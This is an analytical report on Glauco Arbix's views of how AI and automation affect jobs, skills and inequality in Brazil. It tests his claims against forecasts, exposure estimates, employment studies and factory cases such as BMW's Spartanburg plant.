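# Glauco Arbix on artificial intelligence, automation and the future of work

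## Who Arbix is and how he reads forecasts of job loss

Glauco Arbix is a Brazilian sociologist and full professor at the University of São Paulo (USP) who works on innovation and technology policy. Since at least 2018 he has spoken and written about how artificial intelligence will affect employment. He holds that jobs depend on which machines firms and governments choose to adopt and how they use them, not on the technology alone. He also expects the transition to be more painful in Brazil, because the country lags in technology and its schools are poor.

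From 2003 to 2006 Arbix was president of Ipea, the federal government's institute for economic research, and from 2011 to 2015 of Finep, the federal agency that finances innovation. In September 2023, according to Fundação FHC's *Technology and Work* (2023), he coordinated USP's Observatory for Innovation and Competitiveness and the humanities area of its Center for Artificial Intelligence, which the university runs with IBM and the São Paulo state research funder, FAPESP. His background is therefore more in research policy and public finance than in labour economics, and his texts on work contain no job forecast of his own.

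In this report, automation means using machines or software to do tasks that people used to do. Augmentation means using technology to extend what a worker can do rather than to replace the worker. A task is one of the activities that make up a job. Technological determinism, which Arbix rejects, is the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adapt to the results.

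Arbix (2020) wrote in a January article that new technologies affect tasks and not only jobs. This complicates forecasts that count lost jobs. Software that automates a third of a clerk's tasks does not by itself eliminate a job. The employer may give the clerk other work or merge three posts into two.

### The 2018 study and its four forecasts

In late October 2018, Arbix presented the conclusions of a study by his group at a Brazilian-German meeting at FAPESP. Brazil's industry ministry and ABDI, the federal agency for industrial development, had commissioned the study, and about 40 people took part in it. It examined how new technologies affect employment, skills and the income of workers and their families. The study itself does not turn up in searches, so its contents are known only from a report by Julião for FAPESP's news agency. Julião does not describe the study's data or methods.

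Arbix told Julião that the impact of technologies like AI is very hard to measure and that the available figures conflict. Some people predict that millions of jobs will disappear, while others expect more than enough new jobs to replace those lost. His group concluded that governments and companies should help workers whose jobs are threatened to retrain, and it called for more research comparing Brazil with other countries.

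Julião then lists four forecasts of the kind Arbix had in mind. The gloomiest, which Julião credits to "Thomas Frey" of the University of Oxford, is a loss of one billion jobs worldwide by 2022. The most optimistic, from the International Federation of Robotics, is that no jobs would be lost and between 1.9 and 3.5 million would be created in 2021. *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017), from the technology consultancy Gartner, forecasts 1.8 million jobs lost and 2.3 million created. The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) forecasts about 7 million lost and 2 million created in 15 countries. The same four forecasts appear in the table in MIT Technology Review's *Every study we could find on what automation will do to jobs* (2018), published nine months before the talk. The comparison probably came from that table, though neither Arbix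 nor Julião mentions it.

Nobody can add these numbers up, or even rank them, because they count different things:

| Forecast | What it counts | Where and when | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Frey | Jobs lost, with no gains set against them | World, by 2022 | None stated |
| Robotics federation | Jobs that depend on industrial robots, with no losses subtracted | World, 2012 to 2020 | Consultants' estimates |
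| Gartner | Jobs that AI alone creates or eliminates | World, in 2020 | Analysts' prediction, no method stated |
| World Economic Forum | Jobs lost and gained from many causes, including ageing and geopolitics | 15 economies, 2015 to 2020 | Survey of 371 companies, scaled up |

The forecast of a billion lost jobs has the weakest basis, and Julião seems to have confused two people named Frey. Thomas Frey is an American futurist and public speaker. Carl Benedikt Frey is at Oxford and, according to the university, co-wrote *The Future of Employment* in 2013. That study put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation over the next few decades. It gave no number of lost jobs and no firm date, so its authors asked MIT Technology Review to remove it from the table.

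In *The Threat of a Jobless World*, posted in July 2012, Thomas Frey (2012) recalled his prediction that over two billion jobs would disappear by 2030. He named driverless cars, robotic assembly lines and teacherless schools as causes but gave no calculation. Most of the post explains why he expects things to turn out less badly than the doomsayers think. Laitman (2012), in *Half Of Jobs To Disappear By 2030*, reposted Frey's explanation that he had meant the number "as a wakeup call". In a later post, Frey called AI "poised to be a net creator of jobs". The MIT Technology Review table also lists a forecast of a billion jobs lost by 2022 under his name, without explanation.

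Julião's version of the robotics forecast differs from its source. In a study that the federation published, *Positive Impact of Industrial Robots on Employment*, Gorle and Clive (2013) estimated 0.9 to 1.5 million new jobs for 2012 to 2016 and another 1 to 2 million for 2017 to 2020. That makes 1.9 to 3.5 million over the whole period, but Julião has them all arriving in 2021. (The MIT Technology Review table lists the two parts and their sum as three separate forecasts, under two names.) The federation also conceded that "certain jobs may be reduced" in its announcement, which Lydon (2013) reprinted in *IFR says robots will create more than two million jobs*. The table has no figure for losses in the row for this forecast, and someone may have read the blank as a zero.

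To get their totals, Gorle and Clive multiplied employment in each industry by the share of jobs that would not exist without robots. For car making, with 10 to 12 million workers, they set the share at 10 to 15%, which gives 1 to 1.5 million jobs. They then projected growth, added new industries such as solar panels, and added "downstream" jobs such as selling the electronics that robots make. These downstream jobs make up about two fifths of the total for 2012 to 2016. The totals depend on the assumed shares, which the two consultants acknowledged were "the controversial column", writing that no agreed statistics exist.

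The World Economic Forum did the most work to produce its number. In the first half of 2015 it asked personnel and strategy chiefs at large companies how they expected employment in each group of occupations to change by 2020, then applied their answers to national employment figures. It estimated that 7.1 million jobs would be lost, two thirds of them in office and administrative work, and 2 million gained. Comparable data were missing for China, which had 770 million of the 1.86 billion workers in the economies covered. The survey included Brazil. Two of the "15 countries" are blocs, one of Southeast Asian states and one of Gulf states.

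The forecast also has little to do with AI. The executives saw geopolitical instability as the bigger threat to jobs and did not expect AI to advance enough by 2020 to affect employment widely.

Gartner's forecast comes closest to Arbix's question, since Gartner tried to isolate AI. Outsiders can examine it less than any other forecast except Frey's, because the press release gives two totals without showing how Gartner derived them. In the release, Svetlana Sicular, a Gartner research vice president, complained that most alarming forecasts "confuse AI with automation" and overlook augmentation, which is close to a point Arbix makes.

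### What happened by the target years

All four dates have passed, and only Frey's forecast was bold enough to be clearly wrong. The Forum put the world's workforce at a little over three billion people in 2016, so a billion lost jobs would have been about a third of the total, and no loss on that scale had happened by 2022.

The smaller forecasts are almost impossible to test. Gartner's net gain of half a million jobs is less than 0.02% of the world's workforce, and no statistical office records which technology created or ended a job. In 2020, the target year for both Gartner and the Forum, the pandemic also changed employment by far more than either had predicted.

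The debate about robots at least involves evidence. The economist Daron Acemoglu found that robots reduced employment overall in blue-collar American communities between 1990 and 2007. The International Federation of Robotics replied that employment in the US car industry, the largest user of robots, rose by 22% between 2013 and 2018. This reply is weak because it concerns later years and a single industry, and car makers were hiring again after a deep recession, with or without robots.

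The Forum's later forecasts suggest how unreliable these numbers are. Ziegler and Julião, in a second report on the October 2018 meeting, cited the Forum's new estimate for 2022: 75 million jobs displaced and 133 million created. In under three years, the Forum had gone from forecasting a net loss of 5 million jobs to forecasting a net gain of 58 million. Its *Future of Jobs Report 2025* (2025) forecasts 78 million "new job opportunities" by 2030. Its *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) presents four scenarios for the same date.

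### Why Arbix distrusts prediction

Arbix explained his caution more fully in a May 2023 interview in Noujaim, Kipnis and Penz (2023), *Cadernos Vale a Pena Perguntar*, a booklet of conversations with six Brazilian experts. He said that technologies never arrive alone, so it is very hard to isolate what any one of them does to a job. Their effects also take time, and productivity gains are slow to appear because economies do not yet run on AI. Because the cycle has only begun, nobody knows exactly how these technologies will develop. He concluded that forecasts are always very risky and that people should treat them only as forecasts.

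He said in the same answer that today's technologies spread faster than earlier ones because much of what they handle is intangible and travels electronically. He seems to be separating how quickly people adopt a technology from how quickly it affects the economy, which would resolve the apparent contradiction. Many people can take up a tool within months, while output and employment respond years later.

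The 2018 comparison supports his first reason rather well. The Forum's executives were judging the combined effect of robots, ageing, urbanisation and much else, so readers can't separate AI's share from the total. The lag is a more awkward argument for him, because if effects come late, the absence of mass unemployment in 2022 is weak evidence about 2035, and a pessimist can cite the delay as easily as an optimist. His point that the cycle is young was fair in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release, but it gets weaker with every year of use.

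All of this is a reason to expect large errors in the forecasts, but not a reason to expect a good outcome. Arbix told Noujaim and colleagues that he is slightly more hopeful when he looks "through the rear-view mirror", because the great inventions of the twentieth century created new industries and more jobs than they eliminated.

Economists who study automation mostly agree about its past effects on employment. The American Economic Association's *Man vs machine* (2018), a summary of work by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, notes that earlier fears of widespread unemployment did not come true, and that cash machines took over some of bank tellers' tasks while creating new ones. In a 2015 paper summarised by The Journalist's Resource, David Autor of MIT explains that automation raises output, which raises demand for workers, and that the tasks only people can do become more valuable.

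But this record covers only total jobs. Álvaro Comin, a USP sociologist in the same booklet as Arbix, objects that it is not enough for new jobs to match or outnumber lost ones if the people who lose jobs cannot do the new ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo regard the balance between lost jobs and new tasks as an open question. Arbix does not rely heavily on the past either. When asked whether the future will repeat it, he began by saying that many people wrongly think the relation is automatic.

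### The claim about preschool children

Arbix has not always followed his own advice. In the January 2020 article, he cited unnamed "studies" predicting that 70% of children then in preschool would work in occupations that did not yet exist, in robotics, nanotechnology, quantum computing, genomics and AI.

The figure may have its own origin, but it closely resembles a much-repeated claim that 65% of schoolchildren will do jobs that don't exist yet. The World Economic Forum's 2016 report calls that claim "one popular estimate" on its first page of analysis. After the US education secretary Betsy DeVos used it, Chalkbeat's *To back up claim that schools must change, DeVos cites made-up statistic* (2017) traced it, through a BBC investigation, to a 2011 book by the American scholar Cathy Davidson. Attempts to find a study behind it failed. Davidson's footnote cited a US Department of Labor report,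 but according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives the number is not in that report, and versions of the general idea go back to the 1950s. According to HERE's *Preparing for the jobs that don't exist yet*, the BBC thought one third was closer to the truth but still on the high side.

Arbix's version is also bolder than the usual one because he names the fields. In his version, most of a generation would work in a handful of advanced technologies, whereas the Forum in 2016 expected the growing occupations to be small, highly skilled and unable to absorb the people who lose work elsewhere. No one can check the prediction for decades, and even then the result will depend on how statisticians decide that an occupation is new.

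Davidson (2017), in *65% of Future Jobs Haven't Been Invented Yet*, wrote that she had not used the 65% figure since about 2012 and now found it "pretty vague". She guessed that 100% of jobs have changed in some way. Her guess is much closer to what Arbix wrote about tasks a few paragraphs before the 70% figure.

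## What he expects AI to do to jobs, skills and inequality in Brazil

Arbix bases his expectations for Brazilian workers on his point that a job's tasks change before the job disappears, if it disappears at all. In the January 2020 article, he wrote that because tasks keep changing, training programmes are not enough to move people into more productive work. He added that lawyers, journalists, technicians and managers were starting to see their jobs threatened, although most people assumed that only workers in lower-level jobs had to worry.

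### The pyramid and the 20/80 split

In May 2023 Arbix told Noujaim and colleagues that he expects AI to hurt workers in mid-skilled occupations. He used the MIT economist David Autor's image of a pyramid, with the least skilled occupations at the bottom and the most skilled at the top. Until recently, he said, machines replaced only routine work. AI now lets companies and governments automate occupations in the middle of the pyramid, which nobody expected machines to reach. Automation hardly affects the top, where Arbix put judges, psychiatrists and company executives.

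Arbix thinks AI can worsen inequality because the new jobs require skills that most workers lack. He said the technologies eliminate jobs for bank tellers and bus fare collectors, who will not become programmers. He doubts that retraining can reach everyone. In the worst case, a country could split into two groups, one with 20% of its people and the other with 80%. He gave no calculation or date for these figures, and since he distrusts forecasts, they are best read as a warning.

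Banking is the easiest of his examples to follow. Dora Kaufman, a professor at the Catholic university PUC-SP who appears in the same booklet, says Brazil had 900,000 bank employees in 1986 and about 300,000 in 2023. Imagine a teller who pays bills, makes transfers, reports balances, helps confused customers and sells insurance. A phone app takes over the first three tasks, and a branch that needed six tellers now needs only two to do the rest. The bank is also hiring, but mostly programmers and data analysts, and a 50-year-old with a secondary education has little chance of being hired. Álvaro Comin, the USP sociologist, says similar factory workers who lose their jobs often go from registered work with paid holidays and a union to driving for an app, and lose income, security and status.

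The example supports Arbix on skills, but it gives little support to his claim that AI is newly reaching the middle. Kaufman's figures stop six months after ChatGPT's release, so nearly all of those jobs disappeared before generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request) could have had any effect. Tellers and fare collectors also do the kind of routine work that Autor says older machines were already replacing. Kaufman herself warns against attributing changes like these to a single cause.

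José Pastore, another USP professor in the booklet, gives a better example. He imagines a supermarket stock manager who is 40, has a business degree and earns R$5,000 a month. An AI system connected to the tills starts reordering goods as customers buy them, which eliminates almost all of his job. If he is used to studying on his own, he may become a systems analyst and earn more. Otherwise he drops out of the middle class. Pastore says this pattern of a few better jobs and many worse ones recurs in recent studies, and Arbix expects something similar.

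### What is particular to Brazil

Arbix wrote in 2020 that digitalisation and automation would be slower and less stable in Brazil than elsewhere. Comin offers some reasons. New technology is expensive and Brazilian wages are low, so an employer may do better to keep its workers. Companies with more than 500 employees are much more likely to adopt such tools, but they employ a fairly small share of workers, and most Brazilian firms do not have a web page.

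One sign of the lag is the number of industrial robots. In *Quais são os requerimentos e desafios para a inovação na era digital?*, Arbix cited International Federation of Robotics figures for 2019. Brazil had just over 10 robots per 10,000 employees, compared with a world average of 113, 868 in South Korea and 918 in Singapore. He wrote that low automation suggests Brazil could repeat its failure with microelectronics in the 1970s and 1980s, though it is not enough to determine how digital the country's economy is.

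The caution is justified. The figures are seven years old, and robot density, though it may be a fair guide to what will happen to welders, is a poor guide to how soon AI will reach the lawyers and journalists on Arbix's list. A factory has to buy, install and maintain robots, while a law office can start using a chatbot in an afternoon.

Arbix expects Brazil's slow start to make the transition more painful. In his account, poor schooling means that fewer workers can take the new jobs and that companies unable to find qualified people settle for technologies that are often out of date. He wrote in the article on innovation that many firms digitalise only to cut costs and do not try to raise productivity.

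He also emphasizes informal work, meaning work outside registered employment, usually without social insurance, paid leave or other legal protection. Apps and platforms break jobs into projects, and workers supply their own cars, bicycles and rooms. In 2020 Arbix cited "recent research" suggesting that this kind of work, which people had first seen as a step towards a regular job, was becoming permanent. He thought informality would also make it harder for workers to gain the higher skills that the new work demands. This is plausible, since a platform has little reason to train someone it does not employ.

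According to Diario de Pernambuco's *Desigualdades marcam a formalização do trabalho entre jovens no Brasil* (2026), fewer than half of workers aged 16 to 19 have a registered job, and young people in the North and Northeast depend more on informal odd jobs. But secure and insecure work are less distinct than Arbix's article implies. Comin points out that job turnover in Brazil is very high and that many people hold registered jobs only briefly. He also says that most platform workers in interview studies do not want to become regular employees, because they value choosing their hours.

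### What machines lack

Arbix's view of what only people can do has changed since 2020. He ended that year's article with a list of abilities that he said were gaining value and that machines do not have: judgement and decision-making, creativity, managing people, negotiation and emotional intelligence.

By May 2023 Arbix's claim was narrower. He said nobody could imagine putting a robot in charge of a company, because strategy involves variables on which humans are "much more reasonable" than robots. This implies that people have better judgement than machines, but not that machines have none.

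On 2 December 2025, he spoke at the opening of a USP chair in responsible AI, which the university had approached Google to support. He said that for the first time in history a technology drastically cuts the cost of cognition, and that it replaces more than muscle, entering areas that people until recently considered a human monopoly (Arbix, 2025, *De olho no futuro*). He did not withdraw the 2020 list or name the abilities he had in mind, so the change of mind is partly an inference. Still, the question of cost is harder for workers than the question of ability, because an employer may agree that a person has better judgement than a machine and still decline to pay more for it.

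The later statement fits late 2026 much better. AI agents, which plan and carry out long pieces of work with little supervision, now write software and do mathematical research at a professional level. That work seems to involve judgement and creativity. People still run companies, as he expected in 2023, but law and accountability may explain this as much as any lack of ability in AI.

The 2020 article's claim about demand has held up better. According to PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer*, the jobs most exposed to AI are adding tasks that rely on empathy, judgement and creativity 2.5 times as fast as the least exposed jobs. Employers can want more of these skills from people even while machines acquire some of them.

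### How many Brazilian workers are exposed

Occupational exposure measures how much AI could affect an occupation's tasks, not whether jobs will be lost. Daniel Duque reports two estimates for Brazil in *Inteligência artificial generativa e mercado de trabalho no Brasil*, an article for the economics institute FGV IBRE. One is by three of the institute's researchers and the other is by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Nazareno, Garnitskiy and Lima (2025), consultants to Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, report a third, by the International Labour Organization (ILO), in their literature review *Inteligência Artificial e seu impacto no mercado de trabalho*. O Mundo Diplomático's *Inteligência artificial generativa pode impactar quase 40% dos empregos* (2024) includes a regional estimate.

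| Estimate | Covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FGV IBRE researchers, from Duque | Brazil, third quarter of 2025 | 29.6% of workers (almost 30 million) have some exposure; 5.2 million are at the highest level |
| IMF, from Duque | Brazil | About 20% are highly exposed with little scope for augmentation; slightly more than 20% are highly exposed with good scope |
| ILO, from Nazareno and colleagues | Upper-middle-income countries such as Brazil | 2.5% of jobs could be automated; the effect on about 18% is uncertain |
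| Regional study, from O Mundo Diplomático | Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 to 5% of jobs risk full automation; 8 to 14% could become more productive |

The estimates differ mainly because they use different thresholds. "Some exposure" includes anyone with a few tasks that AI could do, while full automation means AI could do nearly all of a worker's tasks.

The findings on clerks, who are in the middle of most rankings by skill, support the pyramid. The ILO rated 24% of clerical tasks as highly exposed and another 58% as moderately exposed, while the highly exposed share was no more than 4% in any other group of occupations. But the FGV IBRE researchers found higher exposure among women, young people, the better educated and workers in the rich Southeast, and the regional study found that skilled urban workers in formal jobs were at greater risk of automation. The people Arbix worries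 about most, who have little schooling and no registered job, are generally less exposed.

The 20/80 split also looks too large to come from direct job loss. If fewer than a third of workers have any exposure, the kind of AI these measures describe cannot displace 80% of all workers. Kaufman suggests that displaced workers compete for the jobs machines cannot do, which lowers pay in those jobs. That could hurt people whose work is not exposed to AI, though she does not estimate by how much.

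### The first estimates of losses in Brazil

Duque asked whether workers more exposed to AI had lost work or pay, using PNAD Contínua, the official household survey, from the first quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025. Because some workers may already have left exposed occupations because of AI, he based exposure on people's profiles rather than their current occupations. Using data from the third quarter of 2022, the last full quarter before ChatGPT, he calculated how likely people were to work in a highly exposed occupation given their age, sex, schooling, race, state and whether they lived in a town. This gives everyone in the survey an exposure score that AI cannot have altered.

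He then estimated, separately for each age group, how the link between the score and employment changed from quarter to quarter. Leaving out the controls, the equation is:

```
Y(i,t) = a + sum over quarters q of  b(q) × E(i) × [t = q]  + error
```

Y is 1 if person i has work in quarter t and 0 otherwise, and E is the exposure score. The term in square brackets is 1 in quarter q and 0 in all others. A negative b(q) means that employment in more exposed profiles has fallen relative to less exposed ones since the base quarter. Duque ran the same equation for real pay. He controlled for anything that affected everyone in the same state and type of area in a given quarter, and he subtracted the trend that predated ChatGPT.

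Among people aged 18 to 29, b(q) became increasingly negative through 2024 and 2025 for both employment and pay. For those aged 30 to 44 and 45 to 59, it stayed near zero most of the time, though pay among older workers also began to slip towards the end. Duque presents the sizes only in charts. They measure the change per unit of predicted exposure, so they can't be read directly as a number of lost jobs.

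He thinks AI is taking over entry-level tasks, and that experienced workers with AI tools may be absorbing what juniors used to do. The result fits that reading, but the design has weak points. The trend before ChatGPT rests on only three quarters in 2022, when Brazil was still recovering from the pandemic. Duque extends it eleven quarters, to mid-2025, so a small error in the slope becomes a large error by the end. He also compares types of people without data on who uses AI, so anything else that held back educated young people in the cities during those years would produce the same result. He acknowledges that the period is short and that the index measures potential, not adoption.

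The losses are also relative. Young Brazilians as a whole have been doing better, so exposed young people may simply have gained less than the others. Jornal de Brasília's *Jovens que não estudam nem trabalham têm mínima no Brasil* (2026) reports that the share of young people who neither study nor work fell in 2025 for the fifth year running, to the lowest level since the series began in 2012. According to Bahia Notícias' *Melhora do nível educacional e recuperação do mercado elevam renda e emprego*, two other FGV IBRE researchers found that young people's employment and income had risen with better schooling and a recovering job market.

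Employers have not generally cut job advertisements in exposed occupations either. In PwC's *Barômetro de Empregos de IA 2026* (2026), the most and the least exposed quarters of the Brazilian market both had about 2.7 times as many vacancies in 2025 as in 2021. This makes a broad collapse unlikely, but it does not contradict Duque, since employers can advertise more posts and still want fewer beginners.

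Arbix predicts trouble for people who lack the skills that the new jobs require. Duque's results are awkward for that prediction, because exposure to AI rises with schooling and the young people in those results are therefore probably better educated than average.

### Whether skill protects

The Chamber's consultants raise a more direct objection. In a review that they present as their own view and not the Chamber's, they conclude that the most skilled workers may be among the hardest hit, because AI lowers the skill that some tasks require. They also think gaps within occupations may narrow. One study they cite followed the gradual introduction of an AI assistant for customer-support workers. Less experienced workers became faster and better, while the most experienced gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

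They also cite a 2024 work by Autor, the economist from whom Arbix took the pyramid. Autor argues that AI could help rebuild the middle class by letting people with less training do some of the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers. Arbix had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from him a year earlier.

The literature is divided, however, and the consultants also cite economists who expect AI to favour the educated. Both views can be true, because a narrower gap among employed lawyers does not help a fare collector who has no job. A narrower gap is also not always good news, since it can come from the best paid earning less rather than from less skilled workers earning more.

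In December 2024 Arbix discussed the job market in *Beyond the Algorithm #7*, a Jornal da USP podcast. Judging by its summary, the episode seems to have covered a study in which demand for online workers in the United States fell by 2% and their wages by 5% after the new AI tools appeared. A machine wrote the summary and credited everything to the host, Marcello Rollemberg, so it cannot establish what Arbix himself said. Some of it does sound like him, including the remark that automation in Brazil is at an early stage.

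The figures match those in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024). The three economists collected work histories from January 2022 to April 2023 for about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a site where clients hire people for short projects. They compared writers, editors and proofreaders with freelancers in fields that ChatGPT affected less, before and after its release. Relative to the others, the writing group's monthly jobs fell by 2% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%. The results for designers and illustrators after the release of image generators were almost identical.

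The podcast summary distorts this slightly. Upwork is a worldwide market, and the 5% is a fall in total earnings on the site, not in wage rates, and partly reflects freelancers getting fewer jobs. The average freelancer in the sample earned around $200 a month on Upwork, so the loss is small, about $10 a month. But the data cover only the first months of ChatGPT, and in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* the same economists add that the losses were still growing when the data ended.

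Hui and colleagues also found that good freelancers were not spared the losses, whether they were ranked by past earnings, client ratings, hourly rates or other such measures. There was some evidence that the best lost most. The economists suggest that AI lets weaker freelancers come close to the quality of the best, so clients have less reason to pay extra. This supports Arbix's claim that AI affects skilled work, but it goes against his idea that the top of the pyramid is mostly safe.

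It also seems to conflict with Duque's results, in which beginners lose and experienced workers do not. The difference may come from how people sell their work. In a company, a senior lawyer can use AI to draft what a junior used to draft, so the company hires one fewer junior. On Upwork, the client chooses directly between a senior and a junior freelancer, and with AI the cheaper one may be good enough.

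## Why he says the outcome depends on choices, and what critics answer

Arbix gave his fullest case against technological determinism in the May 2023 interview with Noujaim and colleagues. Asked whether technology necessarily replaces human work, he said it is a mistake to think that business owners have only one technology to choose. Set out in steps, his argument is:

1. A firm that wants to modernise can choose among several technologies.
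2. Each of them has a different effect on employment.
3. Engineers can design a machine to replace people, or to work with them and extend what they can do.
4. So new technology does not by itself decide how many people lose their jobs, and mass unemployment is avoidable.

Arbix supports the first step by pointing to owners' hesitation. He says they have enormous doubts about what to buy, so they invest late, and a machine that nobody has fully tested can spoil a product or make it unsafe. This is weak evidence, since a firm with only one option can still hesitate over when to take it.

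The conclusion follows, but it is modest. Firms could keep people at work, and nothing in the four steps gives them a reason to.

In his speech of 2 December 2025, Arbix restated the position more broadly. He rejected both dazzlement at new technology and the apocalyptic view of "neo-Luddites" (the Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s). He said the course of AI is in dispute and that different paths would affect people differently, especially the most vulnerable. He also said responsible AI extends human action and thought instead of replacing them. That sounds more like a definition than a finding, because an employer can still buy AI that replaces human work.

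The speech is also partly determinist. Arbix said AI is so powerful that humanity must renegotiate its agreements and habits to survive its course, and that no country can do without it. These claims are consistent with his view that the outcome depends on choices if he means that countries have to adopt AI but can decide how.

### Why hybrid work might pay

Arbix gives firms a commercial reason to keep people. He told Noujaim and colleagues that robots weld aircraft and cars with movements people cannot make, but that people do many things robots cannot. He expects the future to be "hybrid" work, which combines the two, because it is often the most effective choice for the business. He called it an illusion that automation solves every problem.

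Ben Armstrong and Julie Shah of MIT describe how this could work in *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots* (MIT Industrial Performance Center, 2023). A firm that automates gains productivity but tends to lose flexibility. When the product changes, someone, often an outside contractor, has to reprogram and retest the robots, whereas a team of workers can switch over more cheaply. In the 1980s General Motors planned a factory in Saginaw, Michigan, with 4,000 robots and hardly any people. The factory cost more to run than plants with thousands of unionised workers, and GM closed it in 1992.

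But one of their success stories is awkward for Arbix. At G&T Manufacturing, a 20-person factory in Ohio, each machinist used to load and unload one machine. Now robots do the lifting, and one machinist supervises three machines. Output per worker has more than tripled. This is hybrid work, and probably better work, but the factory needs fewer machinists unless it sells about three times as much. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Armstrong says many firms that adopt robots hire more workers, though whether the jobs get better is an open question.

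TUN's *Robots at Work* reports on a study in which using robots to replace workers could raise productivity, as could using them to help workers. The main advantage of using robots to help workers was that employees felt more committed to the firm.

### Automation against integration

Rodrigo Brandão, a doctoral student who coordinated the USP observatory that Arbix had also led, provides the theory missing from the interview. *O futuro do trabalho* (Brandão, 2021) draws on the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, who argue that employment depends on the balance of three effects of technology on the demand for workers. Machines take over tasks (the displacement effect). They also make goods cheaper, so people buy more and firms need more labour (the productivity effect). And firms create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

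The danger is what the economists call "so-so automation", which replaces workers but saves little money. It is worse for employment than automation that saves a lot. Suppose workers do a task for R$100. A machine that does it for R$98 is worth buying, so the workers lose the task, but prices hardly fall and little new demand follows. A machine that does it for R$40 displaces the same workers but leaves customers with up to R$60 to spend on things that other people have to produce.

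Firms can also automate too much. Tax credits for equipment and the cost of employing people can lead a firm to automate work that it would do more productively with more labour. This supports Arbix's argument that the outcome depends on choices, because it means governments already influence whether firms automate.

Brandão's evidence on how many firms choose integration comes from a study of 1,500 companies by Paul Daugherty and James Wilson, executives at the consultancy Accenture. Only about 9% had built close partnerships between people and AI, with new jobs such as "explainers", who tell colleagues why an algorithm made a recommendation. Brandão finds the two executives too optimistic. For instance, they praise software that plans shop workers' shifts without mentioning that it can schedule someone to close a shop late at night and open it early the next morning. He also points out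 that they never say whether these firms created more work than they displaced.

### The BMW plant

Arbix's main example is a BMW plant in South Carolina that makes luxury cars. He said it had reversed its entire plan to robotise after deciding that combining human and robot skills made more economic sense and was safer for people.

The plant is in Spartanburg, and the published record does not match his account. Searches found no report of such a reversal. BMW added robots to a line where people had been working by hand. According to MIT Technology Review's *How Human-Robot Teamwork Will Upend Manufacturing* (2014), the robots arrived in September 2013. Schillmoeller, in the company press release *Innovative human-robot cooperation in BMW Group Production*, describes four robot arms working on car doors without a safety fence. Workers put a sheet of insulating foil in place, and the robots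 press it down, a task workers used to do with a hand roller.

The case still supports part of his argument, because BMW chose between technologies. Ordinary industrial robots could have done the job much faster, but they are dangerous to stand near and hard to fit into a line staffed by people. BMW also automated a task, and MIT Technology Review wrote that robots of this kind were replacing some people while augmenting others.

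Mercedes-Benz made a reversal much like the one he describes in Sindelfingen, Germany. Geier (2016) reported it that February in *Mercedes is Handing Pink Slips to Robots*. Robots could not handle the number of options customers wanted, and the head of production, Markus Schaefer, told reporters, "We're saving money and safeguarding our future by employing more people" (quoted in New Equipment Digest). Engadget's *Mercedes replaces robots with people on its assembly line* (2016) adds that some robots stayed, working beside people, and that BMW was developing similar ones. Arbix may have merged the two stories. If so, he named the wrong company, but his point about cost still holds.

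Spartanburg has since added many workers as well as new robots. In 2013 it had more than 7,000 workers and made about 1,000 vehicles a day (KCUR, 2013). By 2024 it had more than 11,000 workers and over 2,600 robots in its body shops, and it made over 1,500 vehicles a day, according to BMW Group's *First North American press shop*. In both years the plant had roughly seven workers for each vehicle it made per day, so jobs grew about as fast as production.

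BMW then began using humanoid robots. After a short first test, a model called Figure 02 worked in the body shop for ten months in 2025, inserting metal parts for welding, and helped build more than 30,000 cars. In June 2026 BMW announced that the next model, Figure 03, would sort parts for the assembly line. Torka, in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, calls humanoids a "complement to existing automation". BMW told Wood, in *Is AI Coming to Replace Auto Manufacturing Jobs?*, that it won't replace workers with robots, but this is a statement of intent, and the company has barely begun to use humanoids.

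One plant is enough to disprove the claim that robots always shrink a workforce, but not to show how often they do. Spartanburg was growing, and a growing plant can easily add robots without dismissing anyone. The figures also leave out any jobs lost at rival plants.

The evidence on productivity is also uncertain. In 2021, Wilson, the Accenture executive, said that BMW's human-robot teams were "about 85% more productive" (Newcomb, 2021). MIT Technology Review had reported the same figure in 2014 for a cut in idle time, which people in Shah's experiments achieved when they worked well with robots. If Wilson's figure comes from that result, which is only a guess, it is far too high. For example, a worker who is idle for ten minutes an hour and cuts that by 85% gains eight and a half minutes of work, an increase of 17%.

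### Comin's objection: Brazil imports its choices

Álvaro Comin, the USP sociologist interviewed in the same booklet, raises a problem with the first step of the argument. Companies develop these technologies in a few countries, to meet those countries' needs. Europe and the United States have ageing populations and too few workers, so it makes sense for them to build machines that save labour. Brazil then imports the machines, which save labour there too, although it has plenty of workers and needs to find them better jobs. A Brazilian firm may have a choice, but only among products designed for countries that are short of workers.

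Arbix's own example bears this out. BMW's head of innovation explained the Spartanburg robots by saying, "Our workers are getting older."

Brazilian car plants show how a design spreads from one country to another. In Estadão's *Indústria instala 1,5 mil robôs por ano*, a PwC consultant linked the plants' new robots to "global" models, which carmakers build to the same specification in every country. Silva (2017) reported that Volkswagen had installed 373 robots in São Bernardo do Campo to weld its new Polo, and that the industry's workforce had fallen from 136,000 to 106,700. The recession explains much of that fall, but a metalworkers' union leader expected that many of the jobs would never return.

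The best reply in Arbix's texts is that Brazil can influence what companies develop, through public purchasing and by learning to develop AI itself. His 2025 speech weakens the claim about learning to develop AI. He admitted that the new USP chair cannot design algorithms, and said this was a matter of finding people who can. The university had gone to Google, which illustrates Comin's point.

Arbix could make a stronger reply, though he does not make it himself. A welding robot does one job, but a hospital can use the same language model to help its clerks or to replace them. The users of general-purpose AI may therefore have more of the choice than its designers. Comin's own point that low wages slow adoption also supports Arbix, though it protects Brazilian jobs only as long as they are badly paid.

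### Posner's objection: helpful AI also destroys jobs

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that anyone can separate AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them. An innovation usually makes some workers more productive while eliminating other people's tasks, so government subsidies for software that improves writing or programming may destroy as many jobs as they save. Posner (2024) makes this objection in *O futuro do trabalho na era da IA*, in response to David Autor's proposal to spend public money on AI that complements human work. He does not mention Arbix, but the objection applies to the third step of Arbix's argument.

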